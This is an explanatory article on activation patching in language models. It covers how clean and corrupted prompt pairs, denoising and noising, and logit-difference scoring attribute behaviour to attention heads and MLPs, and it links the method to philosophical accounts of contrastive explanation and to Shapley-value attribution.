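# Contrastive attribution from clean and corrupted prompt pairs

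## What are clean and corrupted prompts, and how are they used to score a model's components?

Activation patching is a technique for finding which parts of a language model produce a given answer. A researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies an internal value from one run into the other, and measures how much the answer changes. It is a standard tool in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a neural network's output by its internal workings.

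The clean prompt, written x, is an input on which the model shows the behavior under study, such as continuing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". The corrupted prompt, written x', is a version altered to remove or change that behavior, such as "The Colosseum is in". It is often an ordinary sentence. Some researchers corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to the model's numerical encoding of certain words, while others replace those words with comparable ones, as above. The choice of corrupted prompt strongly affects the scores, because they measure what makes the model behave differently on the clean prompt than on the corrupted one. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of how models answer multiple-choice questions, states that the corrupted prompt "essentially defines the task". Its experiments swapped either the symbol of the correct option or its content, and each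 swap tested something different.

### The parts of a transformer

Transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, first split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Colosseum", which one version of Meta's Llama 3.1 splits into four tokens. The model maps each token to a vector, a long list of numbers called its token embedding. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running state at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to.

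Each layer makes two kinds of addition. Attention heads carry information between positions: a head working at one position spreads its attention over that position and the earlier ones, and brings in information from wherever the attention falls. The MLP layer (for multilayer perceptron, a small two-step network) works on each position separately. In the notation of Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, the state h at position i after layer l is

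h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + m(i, l)

where a is the combined output of the layer's attention heads and m is the output of its MLP. After the last layer the model turns the state at the final position into one raw score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A function called softmax converts them into probabilities that sum to one.

A "component" here is an attention head or an MLP layer, and occasionally a single neuron inside an MLP. A head or an MLP layer influences the rest of the model only through the vector it adds to the residual stream, so a researcher can record that vector in one run and write it over the corresponding vector in another. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this work, has 12 layers, each with one MLP and 12 heads, for 144 heads in total.

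### The three runs

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set out the procedure in three runs of the model:

1. Clean run: run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store the output of each component. The answer r is "Paris".
2. Corrupted run: run the model on "The Colosseum is in" and record what it predicts. The answer r' is "Rome".
3. Patched run: run the model on "The Colosseum is in" again, but overwrite the output of one component with the value stored in the clean run. All later layers then compute as usual from the altered state.

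If the third run gives "Paris", or favors it more than the second run did, the patched component carried information that distinguishes the Eiffel Tower from the Colosseum. The researcher repeats the third run for every component of interest and plots the results. GPT-2 small requires 156 patched runs per pair of prompts if each head and each MLP gets one patch covering all token positions, and many more if the positions are tested one at a time.

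Patching each component separately takes a lot of compute in larger models. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda describes a way to estimate the effects of all the patches at once from two forward passes and one backward pass. The method multiplies the change in each activation by the gradient of the output score, which treats the model as locally linear. On GPT-2 small, the estimates were accurate for the outputs of single heads but inaccurate for the whole residual stream. Nanda recommends using the method to shortlist components, then checking them with actual patching.

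A patch can also replace more than one component's output. PatchLens, a browser tool that Lincroft and colleagues built for people without a machine-learning background, patches the entire residual stream at one position. In their example, patching the layer-20 state at the token "Tower" into the Colosseum prompt changes the model's prediction from "Rome" to "Paris". This locates the relevant information at a layer and position but doesn't identify the heads or MLPs that put it there.

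### Denoising and noising

The third run above is an example of denoising, in which the researcher inserts an activation from the clean run into the corrupted run to see what restores the behavior. In noising, the researcher inserts an activation from the corrupted run into the clean run to see what breaks the behavior. The names are misleading, since neither procedure requires random noise.

Write Y(x) for the output score on the clean prompt, and Y(x, M from x') for the score when the model runs on x while component M keeps the value it had on x'. Then

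denoising effect = Y(x', M from x) − Y(x')

noising effect = Y(x) − Y(x, M from x')

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that denoising tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behavior, while noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. If the answer depends on components A and B together, as in a logical AND, denoising A alone doesn't restore the answer because B is still corrupted, but noising either one ruins it. If either A or B is enough, as in a logical OR, denoising either one restores the answer, but noising only one has no effect because the other still produces the answer. A researcher who patches one component at a time will therefore miss parts of the AND circuit by only denoising, or parts of the OR circuit by only noising.

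A component can get a high denoising score largely because of computation in earlier layers. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps. An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and then a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together and raises the score of "Prize". Noising finds both the head and the neuron, but denoising finds only the neuron, because the neuron's stored clean output already includes the head's contribution.

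Noising and denoising can rank a real model's components differently. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, scored the attention heads of GPT-2 small both ways. On a name-prediction task, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the names in the clean one, and 0.509 when it used unrelated names. They describe noising as the current default for measuring a component's importance, so older denoising results are not directly comparable with newer noising results.

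Both directions come from causal mediation analysis, a statistical framework for estimating how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues applied it to gender bias in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020). They ran a model on "The nurse said that", set a neuron to the value it takes when "man" replaces "nurse", and measured the shift from "she" toward "he", a procedure now called noising. Meng and colleagues introduced the denoising version in 2022 under the name causal tracing, with random noise as the corruption.

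### Turning the output into a score

All of this needs a number for "how far the answer moved", and three are in common use.

The simplest measure is the probability of r, here "Paris". The patching effect is that probability in the patched run minus its value in the corrupted run.

The logit difference (LD) is the logit of r minus the logit of r', which here are "Paris" and "Rome". A component that raises the logit of every city equally leaves LD unchanged, which makes LD useful for studying why the model chose one city over another.

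The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares whole probability distributions over the vocabulary. The effect is how much patching reduces the corrupted output's divergence from the clean output. This metric is sensitive to any change in the prediction, including changes unrelated to either answer.

Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most when the three metrics disagree. The residual stream is a sum of contributions and the logits are close to a linear function of it, so a component that adds a fixed amount to the logit difference gets about the same credit whatever the rest of the model is doing. With probability, the credit also depends on the starting value, since adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40.

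Raw logit differences vary between prompts, so researchers usually express the effect as a share of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs:

patching effect = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

Here is the calculation with invented numbers:

| Run | Logit of "Paris" | Logit of "Rome" | LD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 16 | 11 | 5 |
| Corrupted | 10 | 13 | −3 |
| Patched | 13 | 12 | 1 |

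The effect is (1 − (−3)) / (5 − (−3)) = 4/8 = 0.5, so this component restores half of the gap. A score of 0 means that the patch left LD unchanged, and 1 means that it restored the full gap. Scores can also fall outside that range. For example, a component gets a negative score if its clean output pushes the model further toward "Rome". For noising, the numerator becomes LD clean − LD patched, and the score is the share of the gap that the patch destroys.

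The formula can give a positive score to a patch that restores nothing. If a patch disrupts the model's output so that "Paris" and "Rome" have equal logits, the logit difference is 0 and the effect is 3/8, or 0.375, even though the patch restored no information about the Eiffel Tower. Nanda points out that with a symmetric pair, where the logit difference runs from −x to x, such a patch scores 50%. Checking the two logits separately shows whether the logit for "Paris" rose.

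The same formula is still in use. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) applies it to models counting the letters in a word, with corrupted prompts that change the word, the target letter or both. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports patching experiments on rhyming text in Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, so the procedure is not limited to small models. The prompts in each pair differ in the last word of a line (for instance, "bliss" against "joy").

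### Two standard tasks

Much of the evidence on corruption methods comes from two tasks. One is factual recall, in which the prompt names a subject and a relation and the model has to supply the object, such as "Seattle" after "The Space Needle is in downtown". Meng and colleagues tested 1,000 such statements on GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters). Corrupting the subject lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single residual-stream state, at layer 15 and the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. When they restored MLP and attention outputs separately at that token, the MLP effect peaked at 6.6 points and the attention effect at 1.6. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve the fact while the model processes the end of the subject's name. Zhang and Nanda treat this conclusion as a hypothesis to re-examine with other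 methods.

The other task is indirect object identification, or IOI. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should answer "Mary". The position of "Mary", the indirect object, is labeled IO, and the first and second positions of "John", the subject, are labeled S1 and S2. One way to corrupt the prompt is to replace "John" at S2 with "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. The logit difference is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", so the effect of a component that raises the logits of all names equally cancels out.

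Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out how GPT-2 small does this. The model preferred the right name in 99.3% of 100,000 examples, with a mean logit difference of 3.56. They traced the behavior to a circuit of 26 attention heads that finds the repeated name, suppresses it and outputs the one left over. Heads have the notation layer.head, with both numbers counted from zero, so 10.0 is the first head in the eleventh layer. These are the main classes:

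| Class | Main heads | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate Token Heads | 0.1, 3.0 | At S2, attend to S1 and signal that the name has occurred before |
| Induction Heads | 5.5, 6.9 | Give the same signal by another route, attending from S2 to the token after S1 |
| S-Inhibition Heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the last token, attend to S2 and steer the Name Mover Heads away from the subject |
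| Name Mover Heads | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the last token, attend to IO and copy that name into the prediction |
| Negative Name Mover Heads | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names as the Name Mover Heads do, but lower the logit of the name they attend to |

The circuit also has a few weaker members, including 0.10, a less sharply focused Duplicate Token Head. It contains a real example of the either-or arrangement too. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three Name Mover Heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over the copying. They called eight of these other heads Backup Name Mover Heads. Noising a Name Mover Head alone will therefore understate its effect in the intact model.

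The probability metric can miss heads with negative effects, such as the Negative Name Mover Heads. Zhang and Nanda corrupted IOI prompts by placing the indirect object at S2, patched each head in turn, and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. The corruption had already reduced the average probability of the original answer to 0.03. Since a probability cannot drop below zero, no head could score lower than −0.03 on average, and the threshold for a negative detection was −0.027. Head 11.10 scored −0.022 and went undetected. The same experiment detected both negative heads when scored with the logit difference, which has no such floor.

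## In what sense is the corrupted prompt the foil of a "why this rather than that" question?

A patching score is always relative to a corrupted prompt, so it explains a difference between answers rather than one answer alone. Philosophers call questions of this kind, "why P rather than Q?", contrastive. P is the fact, and Q, an alternative that did not happen, is the foil. A different foil can require a different cause. Lipton's *Making a Difference* gives the example of a famine in India. A drought explains why the famine came this year rather than in other years, but not why India had a famine when other countries with the same drought had none. The better explanation for that may be that the government failed to store enough food.

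In the Eiffel Tower example, P is the answer "Paris" and Q is the answer "Rome". The Colosseum prompt is a second case, in which the model answered "Rome", and not Q itself. Calling the corrupted prompt the foil is convenient shorthand, but it conflates a comparison of answers with a comparison of prompts.

### The Difference Condition

Lipton proposes that an explanation of "P rather than Q" must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart on the other side of the comparison. He calls this the Difference Condition. Suppose Smith has paresis, a disease of the nervous system that develops in a small share of people with untreated syphilis, and Jones does not. If only Smith had syphilis, that explains why Smith rather than Jones has paresis. If both had syphilis, Smith's still caused his paresis, but it doesn't explain why he developed paresis and Jones didn't.

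David Lewis had offered a different test in *Causal Explanation*. He held that to explain an event is to give information about its causal history. For a contrastive question, he also required a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q if Q had happened. His example was his own visit to Monash University rather than Oxford in 1979. The invitation from Monash explains the choice, since it would not have caused a visit to Oxford. His wish to be near friends doesn't explain it, because he had friends in both places.

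Lipton objects that this test is too permissive. If both universities had invited Lewis, the Monash invitation would still pass the test, because it would not have caused a visit to Oxford, even though it would not explain his choice. The Difference Condition excludes the Monash invitation because the Oxford invitation is its counterpart.

Lipton left open how to decide what counts as a counterpart. In patching, the architecture determines this, so the counterpart of a head's output at the last token is the same head's output at the last token of the other run. Any numerical difference between the two vectors can then produce a score. A head can therefore score highly even though it performs the same function in both runs, such as copying the landmark's city to the last position, because it copies "Paris" in one run and "Rome" in the other.

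He also left open what an explanation requires when several causal differences separate the two cases, some of which counteract each other. This is normal in a transformer, where changing one word alters the output of many components. Methods that divide the difference among components, such as those based on Shapley values, still need a reference input and so remain contrastive.

### Temple's objection

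Dennis Temple argued in 1988 that "why P rather than Q?" means only "why P and not Q?". Ylikoski (2001), in *Understanding Interests and Causal Explanation*, calls this the conjunctive view. On this view, a contrastive question has no special structure, and an answer must explain both P and the absence of Q.

In *Explanation and determination*, Gijsbers (2011) quotes and defends Lipton's reply, which uses the example of a night at the theater. Lipton's preference for contemporary plays explains why he saw *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but not why he saw *Jumpers*, since it leaves open why he went out at all. The philosopher John Carroll, who sides with Temple, answers that the preference does explain why Lipton saw *Jumpers*. Gijsbers points out that someone could hate contemporary plays but hate older ones more. That person's preference would explain the choice between the two plays,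 but it could hardly explain going to the theater.

Gijsbers concludes that when answering a contrastive question, the explainer can assume that one of the two alternatives happened. This seems right, and it describes the logit difference well. When we ask "Why 'Paris' rather than 'Rome'?", we assume that the model names one of the two cities, so the components that led it to name a city at all are not part of the answer. The probability of "Paris" is closer to a measure for the plain question "Why 'Paris'?", because it also rises when a component suppresses words that are not cities.

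### Foils and surrogates

According to Ylikoski, people arrive at a contrast by imagination, by comparison, or by both. Someone who asks why John has paresis might imagine John in good health, or compare him with his healthy brother Tom. The imagined contrast involves incompatible outcomes, since John can't be both ill and well, but the comparison doesn't, because both brothers could have fallen ill.

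Lipton argued that in such cases the second person is a "surrogate", so that the question about Tom is a way of asking what would have been different about John if John were well. Ylikoski accepts this and goes further, concluding that every contrast with an explanatory answer is between incompatible outcomes when stated carefully. Gijsbers instead thinks the comparison contains two questions, why John fell ill and why Tom did not, and that one generalization has to answer both. He calls this a contrast of parallels, as distinct from a contrast class, which is a set of possible outcomes for a single case.

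Research on explainable AI has a formal version of the same distinction. An *alternative* question contrasts two outcomes of one situation, while a *congruent* question contrasts the actual outcomes of two situations. Let m be a component's value in the clean run and m' its value in the corrupted run. For a congruent question, the pair (m, m') is a contrastive cause of the two answers if

1. m is at least part of a cause of r in the clean run,
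2. m' is at least part of a cause of r' in the corrupted run, and
3. m and m' are different.

For an alternative question, condition 2 concerns a hypothetical change to the clean situation that would have produced r'. Noising replaces m in the clean run, so it gives evidence about condition 1. Denoising replaces m' in the corrupted run, so it gives evidence about condition 2.

In activation patching, the outputs r and r' are alternatives, since the model can rank only one token first after a given prompt, while the inputs x and x' are parallels, since the model runs on both. Strictly, the corrupted prompt is therefore a surrogate, and comparing the two runs shows why the model answers "Paris" to the clean prompt and "Rome" to the corrupted one.

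*Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) uses "foil" when someone has altered the input and "surrogate" when the second case occurs naturally. But in Lipton's usage, the origin of the second case doesn't matter. The Colosseum run is a surrogate because the model actually ran on that prompt and answered "Rome".

### When does "Rome there" explain "not Rome here"?

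Researchers usually want to know why the model answered "Paris" rather than "Rome" to the Eiffel Tower prompt. That question is too vague to answer directly because it doesn't specify what would have been different inside the model if it had answered "Rome". Its early layers might have misread the name, its MLPs might have retrieved the wrong city, or a late head might have copied the wrong word.

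A surrogate narrows down the possible histories of the foil. As Lipton explains, it holds fixed every respect in which the two cases agree, including those nobody has noticed. The Colosseum prompt selects the history in which the model processed a different landmark but received the same request for a location. It provides no information about a model that recognizes the Eiffel Tower and then retrieves the wrong city.

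The researcher can use the comparison to answer the question about the Eiffel Tower prompt only if the model favors "Rome" on the corrupted prompt. If it outputs "Italy" or "ruins", the researcher has no actual case of Q. The two prompts must also share whatever the researcher wants to take as given.

The hardest requirement to check is that the model reaches both answers in the same way. A model might have memorized "The Colosseum is in Rome" as a stock phrase but look up the location of the Eiffel Tower. Differences between its two runs would then partly reflect the contrast between reciting and looking up, and would not reliably show why the lookup returned "Paris" rather than "Rome". This case would violate Gijsbers's condition that one generalization must cover both cases, even though the weights are the same in both runs.

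Patching has an advantage over comparing Smith with Jones. Lipton writes that the ideal experiment would compare a case with itself, and that people use surrogates because they cannot observe what would have happened. With a neural network, a researcher can come close to that ideal by noising, which reruns the Eiffel Tower prompt with one component set to its Colosseum value. If the model now answers "Rome", the researcher knows which change caused the new answer. Noising therefore addresses the question about the Eiffel Tower prompt more directly than denoising, which starts from the Colosseum prompt. The evidence is still imperfect because the patched run combines internal values that may never occur together on an ordinary prompt.

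### What the two contrasts cancel

The input contrast removes anything that is the same in both runs. If component M has the same value on x and x', then patching replaces that value with itself and

Y(x', M from x) = Y(x')

so the effect is exactly zero whatever the output metric. The same holds for noising. Some of these zeros follow from the design of the model. Attention only looks backward, so at every token position before the first difference between the prompts, all components have identical activations.

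The output contrast removes anything that helps both answers equally. Let w(r) be the vector of weights that turns the final residual-stream state h into the logit of r. Leaving aside the normalization step before the logits,

LD = w(r)·h − w(r')·h = u·h, where u = w(r) − w(r')

If a component adds a vector v to the residual stream, its direct contribution to the logit difference is u·v. This is zero when v changes both logits by the same amount, that is, when w(r)·v = w(r')·v.

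The table gives invented direct contributions for four components. The last column is the change in the logit difference when the researcher patches the clean value into the corrupted run, assuming that later components don't react.

| Component | Clean run: "Paris", "Rome" | Corrupted run: "Paris", "Rome" | Change in LD |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: raises all cities | +2, +2 | +2, +2 | 0 |
| B: raises all cities, more on the clean prompt | +3, +3 | +1, +1 | 0 |
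| C: favors "Paris" for any landmark | +2, 0 | +2, 0 | 0 |
| D: depends on the landmark | +3, 0 | 0, +3 | 6 |

B has different activations in the two runs, and a researcher who measured only the logit of "Paris" would detect it. C contributes 2 to the logit difference on the clean prompt, so a method that splits up the clean run's logit difference would credit it. Patching gives C zero because C favors "Paris" just as strongly on the Colosseum prompt. C helps explain why the model prefers "Paris" to "Rome" on the Eiffel Tower prompt, but not why the preference changes between prompts.

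The model may therefore still use a component that scores zero. Heimersheim and Nanda compare "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts finds components that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but misses any that recognize a political leader or establish that the answer is a country, although the model may need them for both answers.

Redundancy can also lower a score toward zero, as with the Name Mover Heads and their backups. Backups often compensate only partly. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which backup heads made up for about 70% of the lost contribution, which would leave roughly 30% of the original effect visible.

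To detect a component that both prompts use, the researcher has to vary whatever that component responds to. Another option is mean ablation, which replaces the component's output with its average over a dataset, so the contrast is with typical prompts rather than one chosen prompt. This is close to what Ylikoski, following Germund Hesslow, describes as a contrast with the statistically normal case, as when someone asks why this barn burned down when most similar barns did not.

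### Three corruptions of the Colosseum prompt

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the choice of contrast with a clean prompt about the Colosseum. The prompt is in English, is about a particular landmark, and calls for a location. They describe three pairs, each changing one of these properties and leaving the others roughly fixed.

| Clean prompt | Corrupted prompt | Question | What patching locates |
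|---|---|---|---|
| "The Colosseum is in" | "Il Colosseo è dentro" | Why an English continuation rather than an Italian one? | Where the model represents the language |
| "The Colosseum is in" | "The Louvre is in" | Why "Rome" rather than "Paris"? | Where it processes the landmark and recalls its location |
| "The Colosseum is in the city of" | "The Colosseum is in the country of" | Why "Rome" rather than "Italy"? | Where it determines which attribute to recall |

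A component can score zero and still matter to the answer, as the city and country prompts show. They are identical up to and including "The Colosseum is in the", so every component at those positions scores exactly zero. Those positions include the end of the landmark's name, where Meng and colleagues located the MLPs that they believe retrieve the fact. The model could hardly answer "Rome" or "Italy" without processing the name "Colosseum", but that step gets no credit with this pair. It does get credit with the Louvre pair, because the landmark changes.

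The Italian pair is harder to interpret than the other two. A model might use the same components to recall the city in both languages, and much of their contribution would then cancel. But "dentro" means "inside", and an Italian speaker would normally use a different phrase to say where the Colosseum is. The model might therefore not continue with "Roma", and the scores would then partly reflect the odd wording. The scores also depend on the output metric. A logit difference between "Rome" and "Roma" would measure the language of the answer, whereas one between "Rome" and "Paris" would mostly miss it.

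### Contrasting outputs without a second prompt

Some methods specify the alternative output but don't require a corrupted prompt. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) uses this approach to score input words. Given "Can you stop the dog from", GPT-2 predicts "barking". Standard saliency methods, which estimate how strongly each input token affects the prediction, usually give the most weight to the last word, "from". That helps explain why the next word ends in "-ing", but not why it is "barking" rather than "crying" or "walking". "Dog" becomes important when the foil is "crying", and "stop" does when the foil is "walking".

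Yin and Neubig adapted three existing scores. Here, q(t) and q(f) are the model's outputs for the target token t and the foil f, and e(i) is the embedding of input token i.

- Contrastive gradient norm is the sum of the absolute values in the gradient of q(t) − q(f) with respect to e(i). It measures sensitivity but not direction.
- Contrastive gradient × input is the dot product of that gradient with e(i), so it can be positive or negative.
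- Contrastive erasure sets e(i) to zero and measures how much q(t) − q(f) falls.

Contrastive erasure has the same form as the noising effect on a logit difference, with an input token in place of a component and a vector of zeros in place of the corrupted value. So it does contain an input contrast, but the method fixes it in advance. The gradient scores instead use very small changes to the input.

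To test the scores, Yin and Neubig used pairs of sentences in which a known word determines the grammatical choice. In "Many teenagers were helping", for instance, "teenagers" requires "themselves" rather than "herself". Across 12 types of sentence, contrastive scores generally identified the known word better than ordinary scores, both in GPT-2 and in GPT-Neo, a similar open model. For most methods, the advantage was larger when the known word was further from the prediction.

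Contrastive explanations helped human readers only slightly. Ten graduate students made 4,000 guesses about which of two words GPT-2 had favored. They were right 61.4% of the time with no explanation, 64.0% with gradient × input and 65.6% with its contrastive version. Accuracy was 63.1% with erasure and 64.6% with contrastive erasure. When GPT-2's choice was wrong, accuracy with either contrastive method was 52.3%, barely better than guessing.

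Jacovi and colleagues applied the output contrast inside a text classifier. They projected the classifier's final hidden state h onto the direction u that separates the chosen class from the foil:

C(h) = (u·h / u·u) u

This projection keeps the part of the hidden state that the last layer uses to choose between the two classes and discards everything that supports them equally. A feature's score is the change in the chosen class's share of the two classes' combined probability when the feature is removed from the hidden state before the projection.

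One of their experiments used a RoBERTa model that decides whether one sentence entails a second, contradicts it or is neutral toward it. The experiment tested word overlap, a feature that is present when all the content words of the second sentence also appear in the first. When the model chose "entailment", removing this feature had an effect of 0.433 with "neutral" as the foil and only 0.006 with "contradiction". So overlap helps explain why the model chose entailment rather than neutral, but hardly explains why it didn't choose contradiction. An earlier layer may still have used the feature even where the effect is near zero, because the removal procedure erases only information that a linear classifier can read from the final state.

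### Measuring both contrasts separately

Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026), in *Circuit Fingerprints*, take the output contrast and the input contrast from different runs. For the output contrast, they run the model on "Paris" alone and on "Rome" alone, and subtract the final-layer states to get a direction Δr. For the input contrast, they run it on "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is", and record how each component's output changes. If d(c) is the change in the vector that component c adds to the residual stream, its direct score is

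S(c) = d(c)·Δr / ‖Δr‖

The score is zero if the component's output is the same on both prompts, because d(c) is then zero. It is also zero if the output changes only in ways that are irrelevant to the choice of answer, because d(c) is then perpendicular to Δr. A researcher can tell these cases apart by looking at d(c) and Δr, but not from a single patching score.

The method assumes that the state a model forms when it reads "Paris" points in the direction that leads it to produce "Paris". Saurez and colleagues tested the resulting circuits on four small models, measuring how far each circuit's performance fell short of the full model's across a range of circuit sizes. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, the shortfall was 0.06 for their method and 0.03 for each of two gradient-based methods. In Llama 3.2 1B, it was 0.02 for their method and 0.02 and 0.01 for the gradient-based methods. The method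 therefore finds useful circuits without computing gradients or patching individual components, though the better gradient-based method usually had a slight advantage.

In a second experiment, Saurez and colleagues compared the answer direction with actual patching. On 100 IOI prompts, they pushed the selected heads away from the correct name and toward the other, using directions that came only from the answer tokens. The average logit difference fell to −4.07. When they inserted activations from the corrupted prompts instead, it fell to −7.34. The answer direction thus had much, but not all, of the corrupted prompt's effect, which suggests that the two prompts differ in other ways that affect the choice.

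Saurez and colleagues' scoring procedure considers only the final token position and ignores the normalization steps inside the model. Leaving out earlier positions is a serious omission for IOI, because the Duplicate Token Heads and Induction Heads act at the second mention of the subject. They attribute part of the gap between their method and the gradient methods to these two simplifications.

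## How is the difference between the two runs divided among heads and MLPs?

Patching scores for single components usually don't add up to the difference in output score between the clean and corrupted runs. A component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model, so the sum can be too large or too small. To get scores that do add up, researchers use the Shapley value, a method from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Here the players are attention heads and MLPs, and the payoff is the difference in output score.

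### Coalition values and Shapley shares

Let N be the set of all n components and S any subset of them, called a coalition. The coalition value is

v(S) = Y(components in S clean, all others corrupted) − Y(x')

When no component is clean, v(∅) = 0, and when all of them are, v(N) = Y(x) − Y(x'). In the earlier Paris and Rome example, the logit difference was 5 on the clean prompt and −3 on the corrupted one, so v(N) = 8.

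The marginal contribution of component i to a coalition S is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), the gain from making i clean when the members of S already are. The Shapley value φ(i) averages this gain over all n! orders in which the components could become clean, one after another:

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every S that doesn't contain i, and the fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, note that this is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

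- Efficiency: the shares sum to v(N).
- Symmetry: two components that contribute equally to every coalition get equal shares.
- Dummy: a component that never changes the value of any coalition gets zero.
- Linearity: if one score is the sum of two others, its shares are the sums of theirs.

By linearity, a component's share of the logit difference is its share of the "Paris" logit minus its share of the "Rome" logit. By efficiency,

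φ(1) + φ(2) + … + φ(n) = Y(x) − Y(x')

The components' gains along any single order add up to the full difference, so their average gains over all orders do too. For a given clean prompt and model, the corrupted prompt therefore determines the total that the components share. If a different corrupted prompt had a logit difference of 2 instead of −3, they would share 3 instead of 8.

Saurez and colleagues apply a game of this kind to a single attention head. The three players are the head's queries and keys, which together determine where it attends, and its values, which determine what it copies. Each can come from the clean or corrupted prompt, so there are eight coalitions. On the IOI task, the queries got most of the credit in Name Mover Heads, while the keys got most of it in S-Inhibition Heads.

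### Denoising and noising as the two ends of an order

Suppose there are only two players, a component M and the rest of the model. If M becomes clean first, its marginal contribution is the denoising effect, Y(x', M from x) − Y(x'). If M becomes clean last, it contributes the noising effect, Y(x) − Y(x, M from x'). The Shapley share of M is the average of the two.

A component's denoising and noising effects can differ greatly. For head 9.9, a Name Mover Head in GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured a denoising effect of 2.575 and a noising effect of 0.294, using corrupted prompts with unrelated names. Its share in the two-player game would be about 1.43. They define the interaction between a component and the rest of the model as the noising effect minus the denoising effect. For this head the interaction is −2.281, which means the head matters much less when the other components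 are clean.

In a Shapley share with n players, the first and last positions each have a weight of 1/n. GPT-2 small has 156 heads and MLPs, so these two positions would together account for about 1.3% of the weight. The rest comes from states in which some of the other components are clean and some are corrupted, which single patches don't test. An exact calculation needs the value of every coalition, about 10^47 for GPT-2 small, so in practice researchers draw random orders and average the gains.

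### What counts as "clean" when only some components are clean?

The definition of v(S) does not specify how to set the components' values in a mixed run. A component in S can stay frozen at its value from the clean run, or the model can recompute it from its current input, which may be partly corrupted. The same choice applies to components outside S.

Suppose component A passes a signal to component B in a later layer, and only B writes to the answer. The signal is 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and the output score equals B's value.

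| Components in S | Components outside S | v({A}) | v({B}) | v({A, B}) | Shares of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen at clean values | Recomputed from the corrupted prompt | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Recomputed from the clean prompt | Frozen at corrupted values | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Frozen at clean values | Frozen at corrupted values | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 and 1 |

Freezing everything measures only direct effects, so A gets no credit, because it acts only through B and B can't change. Recomputing one side or the other includes indirect effects, so A and B share the credit.

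The choice also determines which single-patch score matches a marginal contribution in the game. When the components outside S are recomputed, a component's contribution when it joins S first is exactly its denoising effect. But A's contribution when it joins last is then 0, although noising A would destroy the answer. When the components in S are recomputed, the last contributions are exactly the noising effects, but the first ones don't match the denoising effects. Both match if the components don't feed into one another, as with the two inputs of a logic gate.

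Tests of circuits generally recompute the parts inside the circuit and freeze the rest at their values from the corrupted prompt. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) does this with the connections between components, and *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) does it with the components themselves.

A component with the same activation in both runs scores zero when patched alone. Its Shapley share is also zero if everything is frozen, but not necessarily if components are recomputed. For example, a component might be active only when the outputs of two earlier components differ. If those outputs match in both runs, the component is inactive in both. But in a mixed run where only one of the earlier components is clean, their outputs differ, so the later component becomes active and can gain or lose credit.

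The token embeddings must also be accounted for, because no head or MLP produces them. If every head and MLP is frozen at its corrupted value during a run on the clean prompt, the residual stream still starts from clean embeddings. The logits are read from the last position, so the output differs from the corrupted run's if the two prompts end in different tokens. It can also differ if only the heads are frozen, because the MLPs still process clean embeddings. In either case the "empty" coalition isn't the corrupted run, so the shares don't sum to Y(x) − Y(x').

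The remedy is to corrupt the embeddings as well. Arora and colleagues treat the input as one more node that can be clean or corrupted. In a Shapley game with recomputed components, however, an input node would get much of the credit, because nothing can become clean before the embeddings do, so any component that joins earlier adds nothing. In the example above, the embeddings, A and B would each get 1/3 of the credit.

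### The same gate under different corruptions

Logic gates show how much the division depends on the corrupted prompt. Suppose components A and B each carry a 1 or a 0. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both are 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one is. Both components are 1 on the clean prompt, so both gates output 1.

| Gate | Corrupted values of A and B | Total to divide | Denoising: A, B | Noising: A, B | Shapley: A, B |
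|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0, 0 | 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| AND | 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| AND | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| OR | 0, 0 | 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| OR | 0, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| OR | 1, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

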